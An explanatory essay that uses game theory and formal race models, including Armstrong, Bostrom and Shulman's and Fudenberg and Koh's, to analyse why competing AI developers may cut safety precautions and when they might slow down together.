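# Coordination failures and multipolar traps as a challenge to optimistic plans for safe AI

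## What is a multipolar trap, and which plans for safe AI does it threaten?

In a multipolar trap, several independent actors each make the choice that is best for themselves, and the result is worse for all of them than one they could reach together. This can happen even if nobody is foolish or malicious. Countries fall into such traps when they build up weapons that make none of them safer, and fishing fleets do when they deplete the fish they all depend on. Many people think that the development of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) works the same way. Developers compete for customers, staff and money, and their governments compete for power. Each may gain by moving faster and taking more risk, although all would prefer that everyone held back.

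In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". By September, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) was citing it with 1,386 names. The statement is decent evidence that insiders see a trap, though a developer that didn't want to slow down would also find it convenient to say that it can't do so alone.

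### Where the idea comes from

The name goes back to the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collected fourteen cases of systems that nearly everyone inside them dislikes and nobody can leave, from arms races to college admissions. In the harshest of them, competitors for one thing can gain an edge by sacrificing something else. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and the rest copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone has roughly the same relative position as before but has lost what they sacrificed.

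In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm that lets its waste into the lake costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm filters, each makes $700. If one farmer, Steve, turns his filter off, he makes $999 and the others make $699. The others notice and start turning theirs off too. Once four hundred filters are off, Steve makes $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still filter make $300.

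Steve's waste does $1,000 of damage a month, but he bears only $1 of it. Economists call the other $999 an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. A developer that skips a month of safety testing is in a similar position, because it alone gains the month while everyone on Earth shares the added risk.

Alexander lists four things that have so far kept such traps from ruining everything: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to erode all of these except perhaps coordination, which it could help or hurt.

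"Multipolar" comes from a contrast drawn by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), on which Alexander's essay draws heavily, also considers the multipolar scenario, which Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. A singleton can stop an arms race because it has no rival. Alexander ended up hoping for something of this kind, a superintelligence that shares human values and keeps competition in check.

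Bostrom was more cautious. If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there is no neighbour to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. Eliminating competitors therefore replaces the danger of a multipolar trap with the danger of a bad singleton, which is a good reason to consider plans that leave several actors in place.

The idea is older than either writer. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest because members benefit whether or not they contribute. Three years later, Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* described herdsmen on an open pasture, each of whom keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Olson thought small groups cooperate better than large ones, which is mildly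 encouraging because only a few developers work at the frontier of AI.

### Two games that look alike

Two developers, A and B, each choose to be "careful" or "fast". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the numbers below to present the case for racing before they argue against it. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

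| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 2 for being fast. So A goes fast whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The bottom right cell is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Talking does little to help, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still get 4 by going fast instead of 3 by being careful.

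The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can wander off and catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma and hold that it describes a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their payoffs, arranged in the same way, are these:

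| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table works only if the column player's payoff comes first. On the usual reading, caution would win whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

Now A wants to match B. If B is careful, A gets 10 for being careful and 2 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being fast. Both "everyone careful" and "everyone fast" are Nash equilibria, and which one results depends on what each side believes about the other. With these numbers, A should be careful whenever it thinks the chance that B is careful is above one in nine. That threshold is low largely because being left behind scores 0. If it scored −20, as it might for a general who fears permanent subjection, A would need to be about 72% sure that B is careful.

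### How a shared danger changes the game

Both tables can describe the same two developers, depending on how dangerous going fast is. Adding a hazard to the prisoner's dilemma shows this. A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. If going fast carries a hazard of 2% a month, the chance of going fast for two years without a catastrophe is 0.98 to the 24th power, or about 62%. Suppose a catastrophe leaves both developers with 0, and the hazard is the same whether one or both go fast. The expected payoff from being fast alone then falls from 4 to about 2.5, and the expected payoff to each developer when both are fast falls from 2 to about 1.2.

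| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A fast** | 2.5, 0 | 1.2, 1.2 |

This is a stag hunt, because A's best reply is caution if B is cautious and speed if B is fast. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the total chance of catastrophe passes 25%, since the payoff for being fast alone, 4 × (1 − risk), then drops below the 3 for mutual caution. With a hazard of 0.5% a month, the two-year risk is only 11%, the payoff for being fast alone is still about 3.5, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Even at 2% a month, A needs to be about 70% sure that B will be cautious before caution is the better choice.

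Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to escape the prisoner's dilemma in a similar way but, strictly speaking, only partly succeed. They argue that racing brings several separate catastrophic risks, so they lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. This makes the outcome worse but doesn't remove the incentive to race, because holding back while a rival races still yields 0. They then argue that the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everybody else, because rivals can steal its model, copy it or sabotage its data centres. This lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But mutual restraint also yields 3, so in that matrix racing never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better. Their argument needs racing alone to be worth less than mutual restraint,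 which would follow if they also applied the discount for catastrophic risks to the lone racer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a harder objection. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms all players equally. That harm counts equally against deploying first and letting a rival deploy first, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and making the catastrophe bigger deters nobody. I think this result conflicts with the stag hunt less than it seems to.

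If the rival is careful, A has to weigh the prize against the danger, because its own sprint would create that danger. But if the rival is about to deploy anyway, A faces the danger whether or not it sprints, so only the prize affects its decision.

Each side's decision therefore depends mostly on what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a low chance that a rival will build a superintelligence is enough to make a country build one. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally ruinous, it builds. If the second figure were 5%, it would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival who is certain to race, but they reply that no rival is certain to race, especially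 before anyone has started.

There may also be no trap. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both play unsafe and 1 each if both play safe. Playing unsafe also earns a player more whatever the other does, so without a final risk of disaster both should play unsafe. Over the whole race, mutual safety is worth 59 and mutual unsafety 68 × (1 − the maximum risk), so mutual safety is worth more only if that risk exceeds about 13%. Someone who believes the real risk is far lower will see calls for coordination as a way to make everyone poorer. However, the payoffs in all these tables belong only to the players, and a risk that suits two developers may not suit the public, which bears the externality and has no move in the game.

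The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change, through penalties, liability or enforceable contracts, because each side gains by cheating even a partner it fully trusts. In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough. Katzke and Futerman point out that inspection works without changing the payoffs, because cheating would be visible and would start the race that neither side wants. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate, and they correspond closely to the parts of a 2×2 payoff table. High trust is the belief that the other side will be careful. Shared upside raises the payoff when both are careful, and shared downside lowers it when both are fast. Low exposure means losing little by being careful alone, and low advantage means gaining little by being fast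 alone.

### Three hopeful plans

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes building advanced AI as services. It describes general intelligence as a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks, including developing new services, with no need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler writes that if safety need not greatly impede development, unsafe development is "best viewed as a bad-actor risk". In terms of the tables, being fast would then gain almost nothing over being careful, so only malicious or reckless developers would choose speed over care. If safety does greatly slow development, ordinary competitors also have a motive to neglect it.

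The race to the top is the idea that a developer's good safety practices attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. It assumes that staff and customers can tell good safety practices from bad ones and care enough to act on the difference. Amodei, who heads a frontier developer, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that he does not expect setting a good example to be enough.

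Gradual deployment is the plan of releasing AI in many small steps and learning from what goes wrong at each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) sets out the plan in full. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. The only way to prepare for such a jump is to practise by treating current systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, each system is similar enough to the next to teach something about it, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

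Under this plan, the developer tests each model before release, watches how people use and misuse it, and turns what it learns into new tests and safeguards for the next one. Meanwhile, the public and its institutions get time to adjust. OpenAI adds several layers of defence, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once. If a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, OpenAI might test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

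Learning by use can work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on a model trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group of the company's own staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. This success was also a warning about how much the earlier tests had missed. The conditions were favorable, though, because a developer loses far less by pausing an internal trial than by withdrawing a product from paying customers while a competitor is ready to serve them.

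Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objects to where the company places the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he reads the post as leaning towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence takes time to collect, and competition leaves developers little time.

The plan assumes that small failures come before large ones, and that developers leave enough time between steps to act on them. OpenAI can control only how long it waits itself. A rival that does not wait gains customers and can still learn from whatever OpenAI publishes about its failures. OpenAI does say that no single organisation can ensure safe AGI, but the collective measures it lists are mostly published research, shared tests, grants and voluntary commitments. Apart from its support for new rules, none of them would bind a competitor. If a fix takes two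 months to develop and customers expect a stronger model every month, each new model is released with safeguards designed for one two generations older.

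## Why would a developer give up safety to finish first?

How much testing a developer decides to skip depends on how far ahead it is, how much it would mind losing, and what it knows about its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a short mathematical model of this decision. It appeared as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Some later models of technology races extend it, and others overturn some of its results.

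### The rules of the race

A group of n developers competes to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A developer's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner switches on its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never switch theirs on, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

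A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values above 1, at which a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success. Enmity depends on the stakes as well as on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners over a new fighter jet, because they lose little by coming second.

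Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a developer's score, so the maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 5, a less skilled developer usually can't catch up by dropping precautions. If μ is close to 0, developers are about equally skilled, and risk-taking decides who wins.

### What developers know about each other

Suppose first that nobody knows any capabilities, including their own. All developers are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and watching an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also has a cost. In the 1/n of cases where the developer would have won anyway, its AI is now more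 dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Developers stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With two developers, full enmity and μ = 1, each keeps half of its possible safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each developer knows its own capability x but nobody else's, the same balancing gives a different answer, because the chance of winning now depends on x:

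s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again with a ceiling of 1.

With two developers and full enmity, a developer with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. A developer with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4, and one with 0.2 chooses only 0.1. The weak developer takes more risk because it will win only if its rival is weaker still. It is therefore unlikely to switch its AI on, so the extra danger lowers its expected payoff only slightly.

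When everyone's capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best developer and the runner-up counts. The leader keeps

s = Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as e.

For example, suppose developer A has a capability of 0.9, B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.2. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.40. Letting A win would give B only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so B undercuts A. If A instead drops its safety level to 0.6, B would have to go below 0.3 to win, for an expected payoff just under 0.30. Letting A win would give B 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so B no longer gains by undercutting, and A has no reason to go lower.

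A therefore wins the race with a 40% chance of disaster. The expected payoffs are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If both had chosen complete safety, A would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. Whatever the developers know, the most capable one always wins, just as it would have if all of them had chosen complete safety. They gain nothing by giving up precautions, as in the harshest of Alexander's traps.

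The leader's safety level changes quickly with its lead and with enmity:

| Lead over the runner-up | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In a dead heat the leader keeps no safety at all, however mild the enmity, so long as there is some.

### What makes the race more dangerous

Averaging over all the capabilities that developers might have, the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors give these chances of disaster:

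| Developers | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, halving enmity cuts the risk in the top row by almost half. Going from two developers to five raises that risk from 42% to 67%, and halving the importance of skill has the same effect. Adding developers nearly always increases the risk. The exception is when each developer knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak developer will win by taking risks. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

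Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would lower both enmity and the number of competitors. They also suggest that funders could favour technical approaches in which skipping precautions brings little speed. Drexler's plan amounts to a bet that AI services are such an approach.

The surprising result is that the race is safest when developers don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would win them the race or only add danger to a race they were already winning. Developers that know only their own strength cut safety if they are weak, but a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when skill varies widely. If everyone's strength is public, the top two developers cut safety to beat each other whenever they are close, which happens more often than all of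 them being weak.

The paper's abstract overstates its result when it says the danger rises the more developers know about each other. In the bottom row of the table, publishing everyone's capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, and the body of the paper acknowledges that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. The only advantage that holds in every case is that of complete ignorance, which nobody can restore. The paper's claim that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance was fair in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Developers now compare benchmark scores with every release, so they know much more.

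### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model the higher score wins for certain, even if it is higher by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, with scores calculated as before, but a higher score only improves the odds. The chance that state 1 wins is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the 2013 results return.

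More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a developer's chance of winning by more. The atomic bomb illustrates this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, developers will be most tempted to cut safety late in the race, once they think they know which steps lead to the goal.

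Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and relax, while others discover that they are close and cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. For the same values, the 2013 formulas, which leave no room for luck, give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private. So secrecy can lose its advantage both when luck matters a lot and when it doesn't matter at all.

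The paper's historical cases are also mixed on whether openness prevents races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Openness might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik was public, and it started the space race, while South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with anyone. These cases and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fill the paper's two-by-two table of large and small gaps, public and private. They show that the mechanism is plausible, but are little evidence of how often it operates.

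Secrecy looks even worse if rivals can respond to each other over time. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities in the game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* make it harder for two developers to keep limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can match.

### Who causes the disaster, and who suffers it

In the 2013 model, the losing developer causes no harm. Real developers test and deploy dangerous systems during the race, even if they never finish it. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each is slowed by all of its own caution but controls only part of the risk. If nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, each keeps only 55% of the safety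 it would otherwise have chosen. This externality makes the 2013 estimates look optimistic.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally, which makes developers less careful in the race between A and B. Letting A win is dangerous for B, so B has less to lose by cutting safety to win. If a disaster instead ruined only the developer that caused it, and the other got 0.5 whether or not the winner's AI worked, B would undercut A only if its own safety level could stay above 0.5. A could then keep a level of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, likewise note that preventing a rival's recklessness is a reason to be reckless only if the risk is shared, although the main conclusions of their model hold even when it is not.

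States may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that autocracies fear it less than democracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy gives up more safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it has to respond to its rival's cuts in safety.

The assumption that matters most for the hopeful plans is that every increase in safety slows a developer down. Some increases probably don't. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, so a developer would do part of the safety work just to satisfy them. Suppose the first 0.4 of safety didn't reduce speed. A could then keep a level of 0.7 in the example, because B would gain no further speed by going below 0.4. Even if they were tied, both would stay at 0.4 instead of falling to 0. The idea of a race to the top relies on this improvement. But a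 developer in a close race still gives up the precautions that customers can't see or don't value, and those may well include the ones against rare catastrophes.

### Laggards who gamble

*Racing to the Precipice* models a single decision. It mentions that developers in a longer race might each reduce safety a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium, but no developer in the model can wait and learn. In the working paper by Stafford and colleagues, waiting is the main alternative to recklessness.

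In one model of a technology race, two states move through three levels of knowledge about the technology, each with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. In any period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

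In this race a wide gap can be more dangerous than a tie, which contradicts the 2013 model, where the leader becomes safer as its lead grows. A state on the first level with a rival on the second has a fair chance of winning if it deploys now, while waiting may let the rival reach mastery and win. In one example, deploying from behind carries an 11% risk of disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version that it understands better, at a risk of 1%, so catching up makes it more careful. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a catastrophe.

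A laggard will take the risk only if losing would be bad enough and its crude technology works reasonably well. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it holds back, and the risk rises when it draws level, much as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. The two models differ mainly in what a developer can achieve from behind. In their 2013 model, a laggard can win only by outscoring the leader, and the leader cuts just enough safety to make trying not worthwhile. In the later model, any attempt might succeed. That seems closer to how software development goes, though three levels of knowledge and a perfectly safe top level are crude assumptions. The results stay largely similar without the safe top level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds some support from human behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, players who had fallen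 behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to stop holding back, and the total danger would rise. Once the technology is so safe that both states deploy it anyway, further safety improvements reduce the danger. The backfire effect is also weaker when enmity is high, because bitter rivals need less encouragement to deploy. These results assume the safest equilibrium in each case, and real rivals may settle on a worse one.

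If the danger comes from frustrated laggards, a leader may want to offer them something. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### When speed is worth something

The 2013 model assumes that nobody benefits from getting AI sooner. Speed only decides who wins, so full safety for everyone is always best for the group. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption, which weakens the case for restraint.

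In one model based on evolutionary game theory, developers play many rounds and imitate whoever is doing well. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers move faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. If the prize is large and near, the outcome falls into one of three zones.

If all developers skip safety, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The group does better with safety only if 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p has to be above 33%. But when developers imitate each other, they copy whichever strategy does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, so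 it gets three times as much, 1.5 times as fast. Safety therefore spreads only if 4.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p has to be above 78%.

When the risk is above 78%, developers are careful without being told to be. When it is below 33%, they race, and racing is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where developers would all do better with safety but imitating each other leads them away from it. With five developers the zone stretches from 33% to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. The model agrees with the 2013 paper on that point.

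If the prize is far off, income from each round's products matters more than finishing first. Developers' choices then depend mostly on how often unsafe developers get caught, and at some detection rates developers can be more cautious than is good for them. The paper concludes that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

That advice depends on the model defining "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff. In the basic version, a disaster sets back only the developer that caused it. In an extension, its rivals lose their payoffs too, but this barely changes the results when the prize is near, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one had almost nothing to lose. The simpler payoff tables and both versions of this model leave out harm to the public.

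A regulator would also have to know which zone the race was in before acting, and the risks of a new technology are hardest to measure early on. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Punishing all unsafe development helps in the dilemma zone but slows useful development where the risk is low. Instead, they let two developers pledge to each other to be safe, and punish only those who break the pledge, by slowing them down. A developer who refuses to pledge can take risks without punishment, but its rivals then take risks too. In the model, this produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone and leaves low-risk races mostly undisturbed. The model also assumes that a developer, or an outside institution, can see when a rival has broken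 its pledge.

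## Can self-interested rivals slow down without being forced to?

In the 2013 race model, each developer chooses its precautions once, so none can respond to a reckless rival or reward a careful one. Real developers watch each other for years and can change speed at any time. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace. They ask when two developers that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

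### A race against a moving threshold

At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable developer, the leader, is at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it may grow with that distance.

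If A is a developer's own capability and B is its rival's, the developer earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

α is how fast a developer's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival improves. Since α is larger than β, both developers earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose, for example, that α = 0.20, β = 0.10, r = 0.15 and g = 0.5, with all rates per year. A year of racing then raises a developer's profit by about 22%, and a year of racing by its rival lowers it by about 10%. Safety work can keep up if development runs at half speed. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

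Two developers start level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they hold their speed at g, they stay at the threshold and never face the hazard. Their profits grow by 5% a year, and the whole future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

times current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard applies from then on, and the future is worth

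1/(r − α + β + hazard) = 1/(0.05 + hazard).

That is less than 10 if the hazard is above 0.05 a year, so above that level both would rather pace.

### Why the leader waits and the follower races

This comparison shows what the two would choose jointly. To find what each would choose on its own, the paper looks for equilibria in strategies that depend only on the two capabilities and the threshold, and focuses on two of these equilibria.

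Under the racing strategy, a developer always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where it stands relative to its rival and the threshold. If two developers are level, they race while below the threshold, slow to speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are somewhat above it. If one is ahead, the follower races to catch up. If waiting is worthwhile for the leader, it slows to g at the threshold or pauses above it.

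Under this strategy of restraint, the follower still races. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so a follower that catches up earns more without adding any risk. The leader gives up its lead and in return gets an equally capable rival, and the two can then pace their development together.

Suppose the hazard is 0.06 and the leader reaches the threshold with a lead of half a year of racing. If it slows to g, the follower needs a year to catch up. During that year the follower's progress offsets the leader's, so the leader's profit stays flat. After that, both pace. Slowing down is worth about 9.5 to the leader, compared with 9.1 if it keeps racing. If its lead is more than about a year of racing, the follower would take too long to catch up, so the leader prefers to race even though the follower would have been willing to pace.

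Waiting also fails if safety is too far behind, because the hazard continues while developers are paused above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.06, two evenly matched developers will pause for up to about 11 months while safety catches up. If safety needs longer than that, they race forever. So it is easier for developers like these to keep to a safe pace than to return to one after exceeding it.

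### Three ranges of danger

The main theorem has two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this type keeps two developers who are level pacing forever. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the example, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10:

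| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | 26% | Racing |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | 45% | Racing and pacing |
| 0.09 | 10 | 7.1 | 59% | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | 70% | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the hazard above which developers earn more by pacing together than by racing together. Slowing from full speed to g removes the hazard but lowers each developer's annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If the hazard is smaller than 5 percentage points, either developer can abandon any arrangement to pace and race instead, which earns it at least as much as a joint race would, whatever its rival does.

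A leader that slows down alone loses 10 points of growth instead of 5, because the rival keeps reducing the leader's profit. The leader will therefore slow down alone only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 0.10. Between 0.05 and 0.10, it benefits from slowing down only if its rival does too.

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make joint racing worth just as much.

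The paper's abstract says that only pacing survives when the danger is high. This is a little stronger than the theorem, which covers two strategies and doesn't rule out every other equilibrium in which developers race. The racing strategy fails when the danger is high because a leader at the threshold would slow down for a while even against a rival that keeps racing. But when two developers are exactly level and one is determined to race, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, since its rival then sets the frontier.

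### Why the middle range is a problem of trust

A prisoner's dilemma requires a gain from cheating a cooperative partner, which the essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calls by its standard name, the "temptation payoff". At a hazard of 0.06, a developer that breaks away from joint pacing gets no such gain, because its rival sees this at once and races too. If the developer keeps going, it ends up in a joint race worth 9.1 instead of 10. This is again a stag hunt, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar case between states that both prefer a pause but fear exploitation.

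A leader can sometimes test a rival's intentions at little risk. Suppose the leader is only about five weeks of racing ahead and slows down at the threshold. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the outcome is worth 9.90 to the leader. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes racing and gets 9.02, slightly less than the 9.09 it would have got by never slowing down. So the leader should try slowing down if it sees even an 8% chance that the rival will join in. With a half-year lead, that chance would need to be 43%.

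This reverses the 2013 result that a race is most dangerous when the developers are tied. Here developers can observe and respond to each other, and a developer with a close rival loses little by trying restraint. The risk of a shared catastrophe can also deter them, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because slowing down may change what the rival does.

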